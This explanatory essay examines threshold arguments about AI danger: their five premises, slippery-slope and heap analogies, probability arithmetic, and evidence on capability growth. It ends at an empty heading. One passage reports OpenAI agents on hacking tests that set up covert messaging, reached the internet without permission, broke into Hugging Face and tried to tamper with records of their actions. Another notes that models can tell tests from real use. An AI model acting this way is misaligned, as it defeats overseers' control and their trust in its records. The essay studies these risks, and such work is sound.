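# Gradual AI progress and dangerous-capability thresholds: the argument, its premises and the evidence

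## What is a threshold argument about AI?

The premises of a threshold argument about AI are that AI systems are gradually getting better at something and that being good enough at it would make severe harm likely. The conclusion is that AI will become dangerous if the improvement continues. People have made this kind of argument about computer hacking, biological weapons, AI systems that do AI research, and machines that are smarter than any human.

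A compact example is OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The developer of ChatGPT reported there how its models had done on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which a player has to get past the defences of a practice system or find information hidden in it. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to stay on this path, so it would plan as though each new one could reach the level it calls "High". A model at that level can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems, using flaws that the software's maker does not know about, or can give real help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant. The whole argument is there in a few lines: a trend, a line drawn across it, an expectation that the two will meet,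 and a decision about what to do in the meantime. (By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the next level up, "Critical".)

The argument's conclusion follows only if five separate assumptions hold, and people who make the argument usually state only some of them.

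### Models, agents and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. It might run programs, search the web and send messages without waiting for a person between steps. This matters for any argument about danger because an agent may be able to carry out a break-in itself, whereas a chatbot can only explain to a user how one works.

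Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models from different dates on one scale. OpenAI uses the capture-the-flag challenges as a benchmark. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. For example, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear cyber abuse, monitors use for signs of attack, and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. In late 2025, it also planned to offer some of the strongest abilities only to vetted customers who work on cyber defence.

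A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will add when tests show that its models have reached a given level of ability. A capability threshold is a level set in advance for this purpose. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR compared all twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine.

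One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a system that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's protections for this threshold include programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users only, paid searches for ways around the screening, and security controls. It is hard for a developer to choose such a threshold and to decide when a model has reached it.

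That row concerns misuse, where a model helps a person who wants to do damage. Another row concerns AI systems that might themselves carry out sabotage, on purpose or inadvertently, while people rely on them and give them access to sensitive assets. Bengio and colleagues call an AI's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms misalignment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* About 1,200 agents inside OpenAI had instructions to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

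Misuse requires an ill-intentioned person with access to the model, so a developer can reduce it by controlling access. Misaligned action can happen without such a person if the model has both an ability and a tendency to use it badly, and it can happen inside the developer's company before the model is released. An argument from rising capabilities may therefore work for misuse but fail for misalignment, or the reverse. Philosophers have mostly written about misalignment. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, sets aside human error and malicious misuse and examines whether advanced systems would seek power on their own account.

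### Score, ability and harm

Someone who says that AI has "crossed a dangerous line" may mean that a model got a certain score, that a model can now do a certain thing, or that somebody has been hurt. Much of the dispute about threshold arguments comes from confusing these three meanings.

In OpenAI's example, the score is 76% on practice challenges. The ability is breaking into a well-defended system through a flaw nobody else has found. The harm would be an event, such as a hospital losing its patient records to an extortionist. A model could get the score without having the ability, because practice challenges are written to have a solution and no security team is watching and changing the defences. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The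 results often seem to overstate usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Chan and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where success on benchmarks may not make anyone more productive.

Scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and a model that behaves differently under test could have dangerous abilities that its testers miss. Scores also have a maximum. Between August and November 2025 the capture-the-flag score rose by 49 points to 76%, so it could not rise by that much again. When OpenAI expected progress to continue, it can only have meant progress in the ability, because the score had little room left to rise.

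A dangerous capability leads to harm only if other conditions are met. For misuse, somebody has to want the harm, get hold of the model, get past its safeguards and supply whatever the model cannot, which for a biological weapon includes materials, equipment and practical skill. Defenders also have AI, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it in cybersecurity. They also consider it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want biological weapons. Some developers include the distinction between capability and harm in their definitions of thresholds. Google DeepMind's thresholds, which METR quotes, are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A model can therefore cross such a threshold while the people around it remain reasonably safe, provided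 that the mitigations work.

### The forecast and the advice

People use the threshold argument to predict that AI will reach the dangerous level, perhaps by some date. They also use it to recommend that people prepare, slow down or stop now, before AI gets there. The two uses need different amounts of evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, separates this forecast from their advice to act soon. They write that the forecast requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humanity. Whether this happens quickly or slowly matters little to their forecast. They advise acting soon because nobody knows where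 the critical levels of capability lie and the last stretch might go very fast, so waiting for a visible warning could mean waiting too long.

Advice to prepare can be sound even when the forecast behind it is doubtful. Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches the level before people would otherwise be ready, *L* the loss that preparation would avert in that case, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*. A forecast with a one-in-ten chance of coming true is a poor forecast, but preparing for it is still worthwhile if the loss averted is more than ten times the cost. OpenAI's plan to act "as though" each new model could reach High is advice of this sort, and a model that fell short would not show that the plan was foolish.

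The advice can be challenged using the same calculation. Stopping sacrifices far more than preparing, because it gives up the benefits of better AI along with the risks, so it needs a higher probability or a larger loss to justify it. And if *L* may be as large as human extinction, almost any *p* above zero will seem to justify almost any sacrifice, which is a reason to be suspicious of the inputs. Bengio and colleagues say this puts governments in a dilemma, because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

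Chan and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, make a careful threshold argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less. They say that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Although they hedge this forecast, they firmly recommend that governments urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. They consider this urgent because, once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

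### The lily pond

The popular form of the argument is a riddle. If a lily pad doubles in size every day and covers a whole pond on day 30, on what day does it cover half? The answer is day 29. On day *n* the pad covers 2^(*n*−30) of the pond, which is about 0.1% on day 20 and about 3% on day 25. Digital Leadership Associates' *The ancient riddle of the lily pond has never felt more relevant* applies the riddle to AI, comparing the field's early decades to the days when the pad was too small to notice. Toback's *The AI Bottle* tells the same story with bacteria in a bottle, which looks 97% empty five minutes before they fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares use a petri dish.

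The comparison assumes that the lilies keep doubling at a steady rate until they fill the pond, that everyone knows how big the pond is, and that nobody will cut the lilies back. It also assumes that the leaf area being measured is also what people fear. For AI, this would mean that score, ability and harm are all the same quantity.

The riddle correctly shows that if something doubles at a steady rate, most of the time before the end looks uneventful, and a person who starts to act when the pond is half covered has one day left. It does not show whether AI resembles the pond. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, calls such doubling stories misleading because exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever. That is true, and the lilies also stop growing when they run out of water to cover. But a limit on growth protects people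 only if it lies below the dangerous level, and the location of AI's limit cannot be inferred from the general fact that limits exist.

### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Yudkowsky and Soares give the most sweeping version of the argument among authors who warn of superintelligence. Developers with safety frameworks use it to decide in advance when they will need stronger safeguards. Legislators have adopted it from the developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached.

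Critics object to different parts of the threshold argument. The Brookings commentary disputes the trend and calls for researchers and officials to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, though its July 2025 claim that progress had slowed has not held up well. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that no such explosion is imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that debates about AI safety should revolve around one.

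Claims this general are easier to check for specific dangers. The table below covers cyberattack, biology and AI research, the three dangers that METR found most often in the developers' frameworks. The abilities it lists are paraphrased from thresholds that OpenAI set for cyberattack and Anthropic set for biology and AI research.

| Domain | An example of a score | The ability feared | The harm feared |
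|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Share of capture-the-flag challenges solved | Writing working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws | Intrusions that damage companies, hospitals or power grids |
| Biology | Accuracy on a benchmark of questions about laboratory research | Helping people with basic scientific training to make and use a biological weapon | A deliberate release that kills many people |
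| AI research | Share of research-debugging tasks solved | Replacing a leading developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost | Capabilities that outrun society's ability to adapt or keep control |

AI research differs from the other threats because its danger is indirect. Nobody is hurt when one program improves another, but Anthropic is concerned that faster AI progress could make the other threats develop very quickly.

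## What has to be true for the argument to work?

Written out in full, a threshold argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Measured capability will keep rising, and by enough to reach the threshold (the growth premise).
2. Gains on the measured scale will become the practical ability that people fear (the translation premise).
3. A danger level for that ability exists within reach, and people can locate it well enough for it to matter (the threshold premise).
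4. Having the ability will lead to harm in the world, given who has access, what else attackers need and how good the defences are (the harm premise).
5. Nobody will stop, slow or offset the process in time (the continuation premise).

Conclusion: severe harm will become likely.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. In the cyberattack example, the growth premise would be false if models kept setting records but stalled below the level a real attack requires. The translation premise would fail if a model solved every practice challenge but got nowhere against a real company. The threshold premise would fail if break-ins became slightly more common with each new model and there was no level at which things got much worse. The harm premise would fail if defenders got the model first and repaired the flaws before anyone attacked. The continuation premise would fail if the developer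 saw the danger coming and withheld the model.

The last two premises are easy to confuse because both concern defences. The harm premise is about the world as it is when the ability arrives, while the continuation premise is about what people do because they see the ability coming. The same software repair should therefore count against only one of them.

### The premises that go unsaid

People who make a threshold argument nearly always state the growth premise, often with a chart, and they usually describe the dangerous level in some way. They tend to leave the translation and continuation premises unstated, and they often describe the harm instead of stating the harm premise.

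Some evidence suggests that people arguing about AI state their forecasts more often than their causal claims and definitions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks and effects of AI between 2018 and 2026. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the guest had not stated. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their factual claims, but left out about a third of their causal claims and 40% of their definitions. The growth premise is a forecast, the translation and harm premises are causal claims, and the threshold premise depends on a definition of what counts as dangerous.

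The continuation premise fits the pattern less well. It is also a forecast, but one that nobody will act, which people probably don't think to mention. The method may also have credited muddled guests with premises they never held, because the language models filled in missing premises by assuming that each guest was being coherent.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, to see where they first part ways. About 40% of these root disagreements were about causes and 26% were about forecasts, while only 19% were about present facts. One of their pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time for countermeasures, so gradual progress is part of his case for calm. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves,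 and points out that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Both men think that capability will go on rising. They disagree about whether people can keep up with it, which is the continuation premise. (Other optimists deny that premise on the ground that AI is only an existential risk because of human frailty, which people can reduce, an argument that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out in numbered steps.)

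### Why "it keeps improving" is not enough

A model can improve every year and still never become dangerous, because its gains may shrink too quickly to add up to the threshold. Suppose that its capability rises by 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, and by half the previous gain in every year after that. After *n* years the total gain is 1 − 1/2^*n*, which is always less than 1. If danger begins at a total gain of 1.1, the model will never reach it.

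Shrinking gains don't guarantee safety. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on also get smaller every year, but their sum grows without limit and passes the danger threshold of 1.1 in the fourth year. After two years, the halving gains total 0.75 and these total 0.83, a difference that a noisy benchmark could easily fail to detect. The position of the threshold matters as much as how the gains shrink. If danger began at 0.9 instead of 1.1, even the halving gains would reach it in the fourth year.

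The argument also needs more than growth without a ceiling, because such growth can still be very slow. With yearly gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is certain to pass a threshold of 10 eventually, but it takes more than 33,000 years.

A fixed minimum yearly gain would be enough. If capability rises by at least *g* each year and the threshold is a distance *D* away, the model will cross it within about *D*/*g* years. With gains of at least 0.05 a year and a gap of 0.6, that is twelve years. A defender of the growth premise therefore has to give evidence about both the pace and the distance. The fact that AI improved again this year is evidence about neither, unless we also know how much it improved and how far it has to go.

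*The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* criticizes a similar gap in arguments about genetic technology: people who predict a slide from one technology to a worse one often neglect the specific scientific advances the slide would require. For example, the prediction that genetic enhancement will create an underclass of people who can't afford it assumes that scientists will be able to edit many genes at once to powerful effect, and that companies will sell the service privately.

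### Is it a slippery slope?

A threshold argument somewhat resembles a slippery slope argument, in which someone opposes a seemingly harmless step because of where it will lead. The resemblance can hurt the threshold argument because logic textbooks usually list slippery slopes among the fallacies, so the label alone may put a speaker on the defensive before anyone has looked at the premises.

The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find three elements in every argument of this kind: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later "danger case" that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which making the first decision raises the chance of making the later one. A trend in AI capability alone lacks the third element, because rising scores do not establish that an earlier model made a later one more likely.

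In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, the argumentation theorist Walton (2015) gives a more detailed scheme with six premises and a conclusion. In his example, a father, Bob, warns his daughter Alice not to accept a free sample of heroin at a party. The table compares Bob's argument with an AI version.

| Walton's premise | Bob's argument to Alice | An AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: someone is considering a first action | Alice is thinking of trying heroin | A developer is thinking of training a somewhat better model |
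| Sequential: that action would lead to another, and so on | She will probably take it again | The model will bring in money and know-how for the next one, and rivals will respond |
| Indeterminacy: the sequence has a grey zone without exact edges | Some people become addicted quickly and others slowly | Nobody knows at which model the developer will lose the power to stop |
| Control: up to some point in the grey zone, the person can stop | At first Alice can stop whenever she likes | For now the developer can cancel or withdraw a model |
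| Loss of control: after that point, the person has to go on | Once addicted, she can't stop | Competition, or the AI systems themselves, will carry the process on |
| Catastrophic outcome: the sequence ends in disaster | She loses her health, her family or her life | The models cause severe harm |
| Conclusion: don't take the first action | Alice should not try heroin | The developer should not train the model |

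Walton adds "drivers", forces that push a person from one step to the next. Pleasure drives Alice's early steps, and withdrawal symptoms drive the later ones. Walton thinks Bob's argument is reasonable, and that the slope is slippery because the grey zone combines with the loss of control. Alice is right at first when she tells herself she can stop, but she has no way to know when that is no longer true.

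The AI version fits this scheme badly in several places. Alice has not yet taken heroin, but AI developers took their first step long ago, so advice to them can only be about the next model. Alice also decides only for herself, whereas if one AI developer stops, the others may carry on. There may therefore never have been anyone with the control that somebody loses in the scheme.

A subtler problem is that Walton's grey zone is the stretch in which a person loses control, whereas the uncertain boundary in a threshold argument is usually the one between safe and dangerous ability. Loss of control and dangerous ability need not occur together. A developer might find that a model can break into well-defended systems but still be able to switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, gives up control of that model at once, with no grey zone,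 and may do so well before or well after the model becomes dangerous.

The scheme best fits the fear of an intelligence explosion. The drivers are plausible in that case because each system might help to build the next. Chan and colleagues worry that the window for action may close, meaning that people may lose control at a point nobody can identify beforehand.

Walton's scheme also helps show what a short argument leaves out. When Britain legalised a treatment that gives a baby genetic material from three people, opponents called it the first step on the road to designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton sides with the reply because the opponents had given only a first step and a last one, but he doesn't consider the matter settled, since they could still supply the steps between. "AI keeps improving, so it will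 become dangerous" also leaves out the steps between. Walton notes that a critic who fills in such gaps for a speaker may end up refuting premises the speaker never held.

*The Economist*'s reply leaves open what would stop the slide. *Is selecting better than modifying?* examines a similar fear, that editing genes to treat severe hereditary disease will lead to editing them for height or charisma. For that to happen, the science must be feasible, something must push society towards it, and laws must be unable to prevent it. The third condition is effectively a continuation premise.

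Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that Walton wrote his scheme to suit the drug example. An addict stops making rational decisions, but a society that permits small genetic changes to embryos can still think clearly about bigger ones. Hinton would keep the term "slippery slope" for arguments about principles. In his version, accepting proposal (a) means giving up a principle that people need in order to argue against proposals (b) to (z), and (z) is clearly bad. For example, a developer with a rule never to release a model before its safety tests are complete might make an exception because a rival has just launched something. It would then have a weaker case against a second exception. Hinton regards an argument based on a chain of causes, however long, as an ordinary argument from bad consequences "with greater story-telling", which should be judged on the empirical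 evidence.

Hinton seems right about this, at least for AI. Most threshold arguments are forecasts about causes, so calling one a slippery slope is a weak objection, though the argument still needs evidence for its forecast.

### LaFollette's case against slope arguments

In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, LaFollette (2005) accepts that some slippery slope arguments are sound but advises people to avoid them anyway. He describes such arguments as starting with an action that is acceptable on the face of it. The second premise is that if we do it, a series of small, similar steps will probably bring about some further circumstances. The third is that those circumstances are immoral, and the conclusion is that the action is probably immoral too. The argument depends on the second premise, and LaFollette thinks that people use slippery slope arguments when they have little evidence for it. Someone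 who opposes a speed limit of 90 miles an hour can cite what happened to road deaths when the limit rose from 55 to 65, and does not need a slippery slope argument. A counsellor who tells an alcoholic client not to have even one drink at an office party can point to what happened the last few times the client drank.

LaFollette is hardest on what he calls, following another author, the apocalyptic version. Here the speaker argues that a disaster would be so terrible that any risk of it is too much, without claiming that it is likely. LaFollette replies that one could oppose educating the poor in the same way, on the ground that it might lead to a nuclear meltdown. Everybody would laugh, because nothing connects the two. Opponents of nuclear power do have a case, but only because there is evidence that reactors can melt down, and they also have to weigh what happens to a country that goes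 without the power. A terrible outcome is a reason to avoid an action only once someone has shown a link between them.

A threshold argument backed by a measured trend is more like the speed-limit case than the meltdown. But the speed-limit data measured deaths, the outcome in dispute, while most of the data on AI measure test scores. Test scores are relevant to the growth premise, but the translation and harm premises need separate evidence.

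LaFollette also objects that slope arguments protect the status quo. Defenders of slavery and opponents of women's rights used them freely. This objection has less force against AI warnings than against most other slope arguments, since the status quo in AI is rapid change. He adds that many slopes lead upwards, to improvement, as when people learn from experience. This point does apply to AI, because each step towards a dangerous ability may also be a step towards better medicine or more secure software.

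A more basic objection, which Rizzo and Whitman call the automaton objection, is that people can simply refuse the later decision when the time comes if it is a bad one. They answer that earlier decisions can make later ones more tempting, and that people who have accepted one argument find similar ones harder to reject. Their main reply is that many people with different interests make these decisions, so there is no single "we" that can refuse. Whether AI developers and governments can refuse is an empirical question that falls under the continuation premise.

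They also distinguish a slippery slope argument from a slippery slope event. A warning can be so persuasive that people act on it and the event never happens. If someone warns that AI will soon be able to do great damage, and developers then add safeguards and no damage follows, the warning may still have been correct. But such a warning is harder to check. A forecaster who claims that a warning prevented a disaster should have said beforehand what would happen if nobody acted, and should be able to show that the safeguards made the difference.

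### Trends, chains and heaps

Three quite different kinds of reasoning can lie behind the words "step by step", and each one goes wrong in its own way.

One version of the argument extends a trend to a fixed threshold. OpenAI did this with its hacking results when it planned as though each new model could reach its "High" capability level. This version doesn't require each model to lead to the next. Growing budgets and better chips could explain all of the improvements, in which case cancelling one model would hardly affect the next. A critic has to show that the trend will slow, that the threshold is further off than it seems, or that the scale measures the wrong thing.

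Someone may instead be describing a chain in which each step causes the next, as when an AI system helps to design its successor. In that case, cancelling one model affects the later ones, and a critic only has to find one step that wouldn't cause the next. The chain may also speed up as it goes, whereas an extended trend speeds up only if it was already doing so.

The third kind of reasoning is the heap paradox, or sorites, which philosophers usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) starts from the premise that one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and so on, until a million grains don't make a heap. The reasoning also works backwards. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never makes a difference, so a single grain is a heap.

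Applied to AI, the paradox starts with an early chatbot that was not dangerous. If each new model is only slightly better than the one before, and a slight improvement can't make a safe model dangerous, then no model will ever be dangerous. The same reasoning works in reverse. A system that could defeat every security team on Earth would be dangerous, and so would a slightly weaker one. Repeating that step eventually leads to the conclusion that a pocket calculator is dangerous. This reasoning implies both that every model is safe and that every machine is dangerous, so it must contain a mistake.

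Philosophers disagree about what the mistake is, but most of them think there is one. According to the epistemic theory, "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one of the steps is false. According to a rival theory, supervaluationism, there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and a statement is true if it is true under all of them. Every one of them draws a line that some grain crosses, so it is false that no grain ever makes a difference, even though nobody can point to the grain that does.

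Rizzo and Whitman use a numerical example to show how sensible people can reason like this without noticing. Cases lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 is the clearest case against it. Two cases are similar if they are less than 0.1 apart, and a court treats similar cases alike. The court takes the action at 0.95, then at 0.9 because the cases are similar, then at 0.85. After seventeen such steps, it takes the action at 0.1, where it should plainly have refused. The error is to assume that if *x* is similar to *y* and *y* is similar to *z*, then *x* is similar to *z*.

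A developer could make the same error with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. On a hazard scale from 0 to 100, a rule might permit any release that adds less than 3 points. Each released model would then count as an existing tool in the next comparison. Twenty releases that add 2.5 points each would all be permitted, but together they would raise the hazard by 50 points. The rule is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a slightly better tool does little good when people already have one nearly as strong. Over a series of releases, the developer also needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline.

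There can also be a real difference between safe and dangerous models even if nobody can say exactly where danger begins. Walton reports that Thouless, in a logic book of 1930, described the fallacy of denying a difference because no exact line can be drawn. No exact speed separates safe driving past a school from dangerous driving, but 20 miles an hour and 100 are still very different. If people can agree that the unclear range for some ability runs from 60 to 80 on a suitable scale, then a model at 40 is below it and a model at 90 is above it, and they only need to argue about the models in between.

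The threshold premise can be true even if the threshold is vague. It would fail if the range of borderline cases were so wide that it included every model anyone is likely to build, because the threshold then couldn't guide any decision.

People can also draw a somewhat arbitrary line inside the band, or at its lower edge, and hold to it. Walton thinks such a "bright line" is one of the best replies to a slippery slope argument, and the developers' capability thresholds are attempts at one. Rizzo and Whitman are less confident. Their example is a rule that a court may execute a murderer with an IQ of 71 but not one with an IQ of 70. Because the rule is arbitrary, someone will ask why it shouldn't move by a point, and then by another. That is a weakness, but moving a line once doesn't prove that it will keep moving. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* makes this point about the limit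 on how long scientists may grow human embryos for research.

### Putting probabilities on the premises

Suppose that someone thinks each of the five premises has a probability of 0.8 and that they are independent, so that learning that one is true says nothing about the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. A person can find every premise likely and still think that the argument as a whole probably fails. (A one-in-three chance of severe harm would of course be ample reason to prepare.)

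The premises are unlikely to be independent, but their probabilities can still be multiplied if each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The calculation starts with the chance of the growth premise, multiplies it by the chance of the translation premise if the growth premise is true, then by the chance of the threshold premise if both of those are true, and so on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point when it separates the chance of an AI catastrophe from the chance that the catastrophe is permanent.

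Problems arise when people use unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. If five premises each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the premises are always either all true or all false. It is 0 if each premise is false in a different fifth of the possible cases, because then every case has a false premise.

Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities gives too low a figure when the premises support one another. If models keep improving and the improvements turn into practical hacking ability, a danger level is more likely to be within reach. With conditional probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, the product is about 0.62 instead of 0.33.

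Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities gives too high a figure when the truth of some premises makes another less likely. For example, rapid and visible progress towards a dangerous ability might move governments to act, which would make the continuation premise less likely to hold. If that premise has a probability of 0.8 in general but only 0.5 when the other four are true, the product falls to about 0.20.

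In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked through a many-step argument of this kind and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He warned that people may treat later premises as more independent of earlier ones than they are, because it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones have turned out true. He also warned that the answer may depend too much on the number of premises. If people give each premise a probability of 0.9 because they are reluctant to go higher, a ten-step argument gets about 0.35 and a twenty-step argument gets about 0.12, even if it is the same argument divided more finely.

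Carlsmith also treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true. Likewise, the product for the five premises here is the chance that the argument is sound, and the chance of severe harm may be higher. For example, if the growth premise is false because progress has stopped, existing models could still do harm that nobody has yet thought of.

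Harm can also come by more than one route. If cyberattack, biology and automated AI research each had an independent 0.3 chance of leading to severe harm, the chance that none did would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and the chance that at least one did would be about 0.66. So two people may agree on every fact and still reach different estimates, if one multiplies the probabilities of the premises and gets a third while the other combines the routes and gets two thirds.

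The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that a long list of alternative routes can make almost anything look probable, just as a long list of necessary stages can make almost anything look improbable. It is easy to think of ten routes, and if they are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one leads to the outcome is 0.65.

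Routes also tend to share causes. If three routes each have a probability of 0.3, the probability of at least one is between 0.3, if they always occur together, and 0.9, if no two ever do. Suppose all three depend on the growth premise, which has a probability of 0.5, and each independently has a 0.6 chance of leading to harm if the premise is true and none if it is false. Each route still has a probability of 0.3, but the chance of at least one is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.47. Harm by at least one route is about 94% likely if the growth premise is true and impossible if it is false, so nearly all the uncertainty about whether any of the three occurs is uncertainty about whether capability keeps rising.

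## Will capability keep rising?

The oldest objection to the growth premise, which goes back about sixty years, is that AI may be getting better at something that does not lead to the feared ability. Later critics mostly accept that progress leads toward that ability but expect the progress to stop. Events have since tested both objections, and METR's measurements have let people put dates on the predicted growth.

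### Trees and the moon

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think that his colleagues misunderstood their own progress. Their programs translated simple sentences passably, and they assumed that further progress of the same kind would lead to good translation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". It is the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards real intelligence, so that any improvement brings it closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed it first among four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her examples included the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3, both of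 which admirers had hailed as steps towards general intelligence.

The objection is logically sound. Progress can be real and continue every year without ever reaching a given threshold, just as a monkey could climb a taller tree every year and never reach the moon.

Past arguments that AI would hit a limit have a more mixed record. In 1960 Bar-Hillel described a boy looking for his toy box and finding it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work this out, since it would need to know a great deal about the world. Today's language models do it easily. Researchers got there by abandoning the dictionaries and hand-written rules of 1950s translation programs and building systems that learn from huge amounts of text. Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of his time but wrong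 to think that no other method would work.

The objection therefore has most force against forecasts of superintelligence that rely on the length of tasks models can finish. Models that can do increasingly long tasks that people already do might or might not be on the way to outthinking everyone. The objection is weaker when the feared ability is itself a long programming job, such as finding a flaw in a system and writing an attack that uses it, because the length of the programming jobs that models can finish is then at least a relevant measure.

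### Ceilings, and the wall of 2024

Brookings objects that exponential growth in a finite system must end. This is true of AI too, but the end may not be visible in the data until it is close.

Growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off. If a quantity *x* grows in this way towards a ceiling *K*, its growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is the starting rate. The growth rate is therefore 10% below *r* at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below it at half. METR's figures for AI progress can move by a fifth when METR changes its set of test tasks, so nobody could detect a 10% slowdown in them. In November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person about 40 hours. If the ceiling were 400 hours, growth would have slowed by only about 10% at that point, and the ceiling would be almost undetectable.

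METR has considered fitting a logistic curve to its data and rejects the idea for a similar reason. It has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and fitting such a curve to the early part alone gives very different estimates of the ceiling after tiny changes in the data. A defender of the growth premise therefore can't infer from steady growth that the ceiling is high.

In late 2024 the objection became more specific. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Commentators declared that AI progress had stalled.

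The 2024 reports of a slowdown were a poor guide to capability, though they may well have been accurate about pretraining at the time. A developer that gets less from one method has every reason to move its money to another. Developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and they let models work for longer before answering. Measured progress got faster. Pretraining has since sped up too, by METR's calculation from OpenAI's own figures.

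The same reasoning produced a subtler forecast early in 2026, that progress would drop back to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had started from a small share of training budgets, so developers could increase it very quickly for a year or two. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026, but it could still come in 2027. Total spending has limits as well. Developers have been multiplying their computing power by three or four every year, and continuing this after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. This is the most serious reason to expect growth to slow, though it doesn't imply that growth will stop.

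### How METR measures a time horizon

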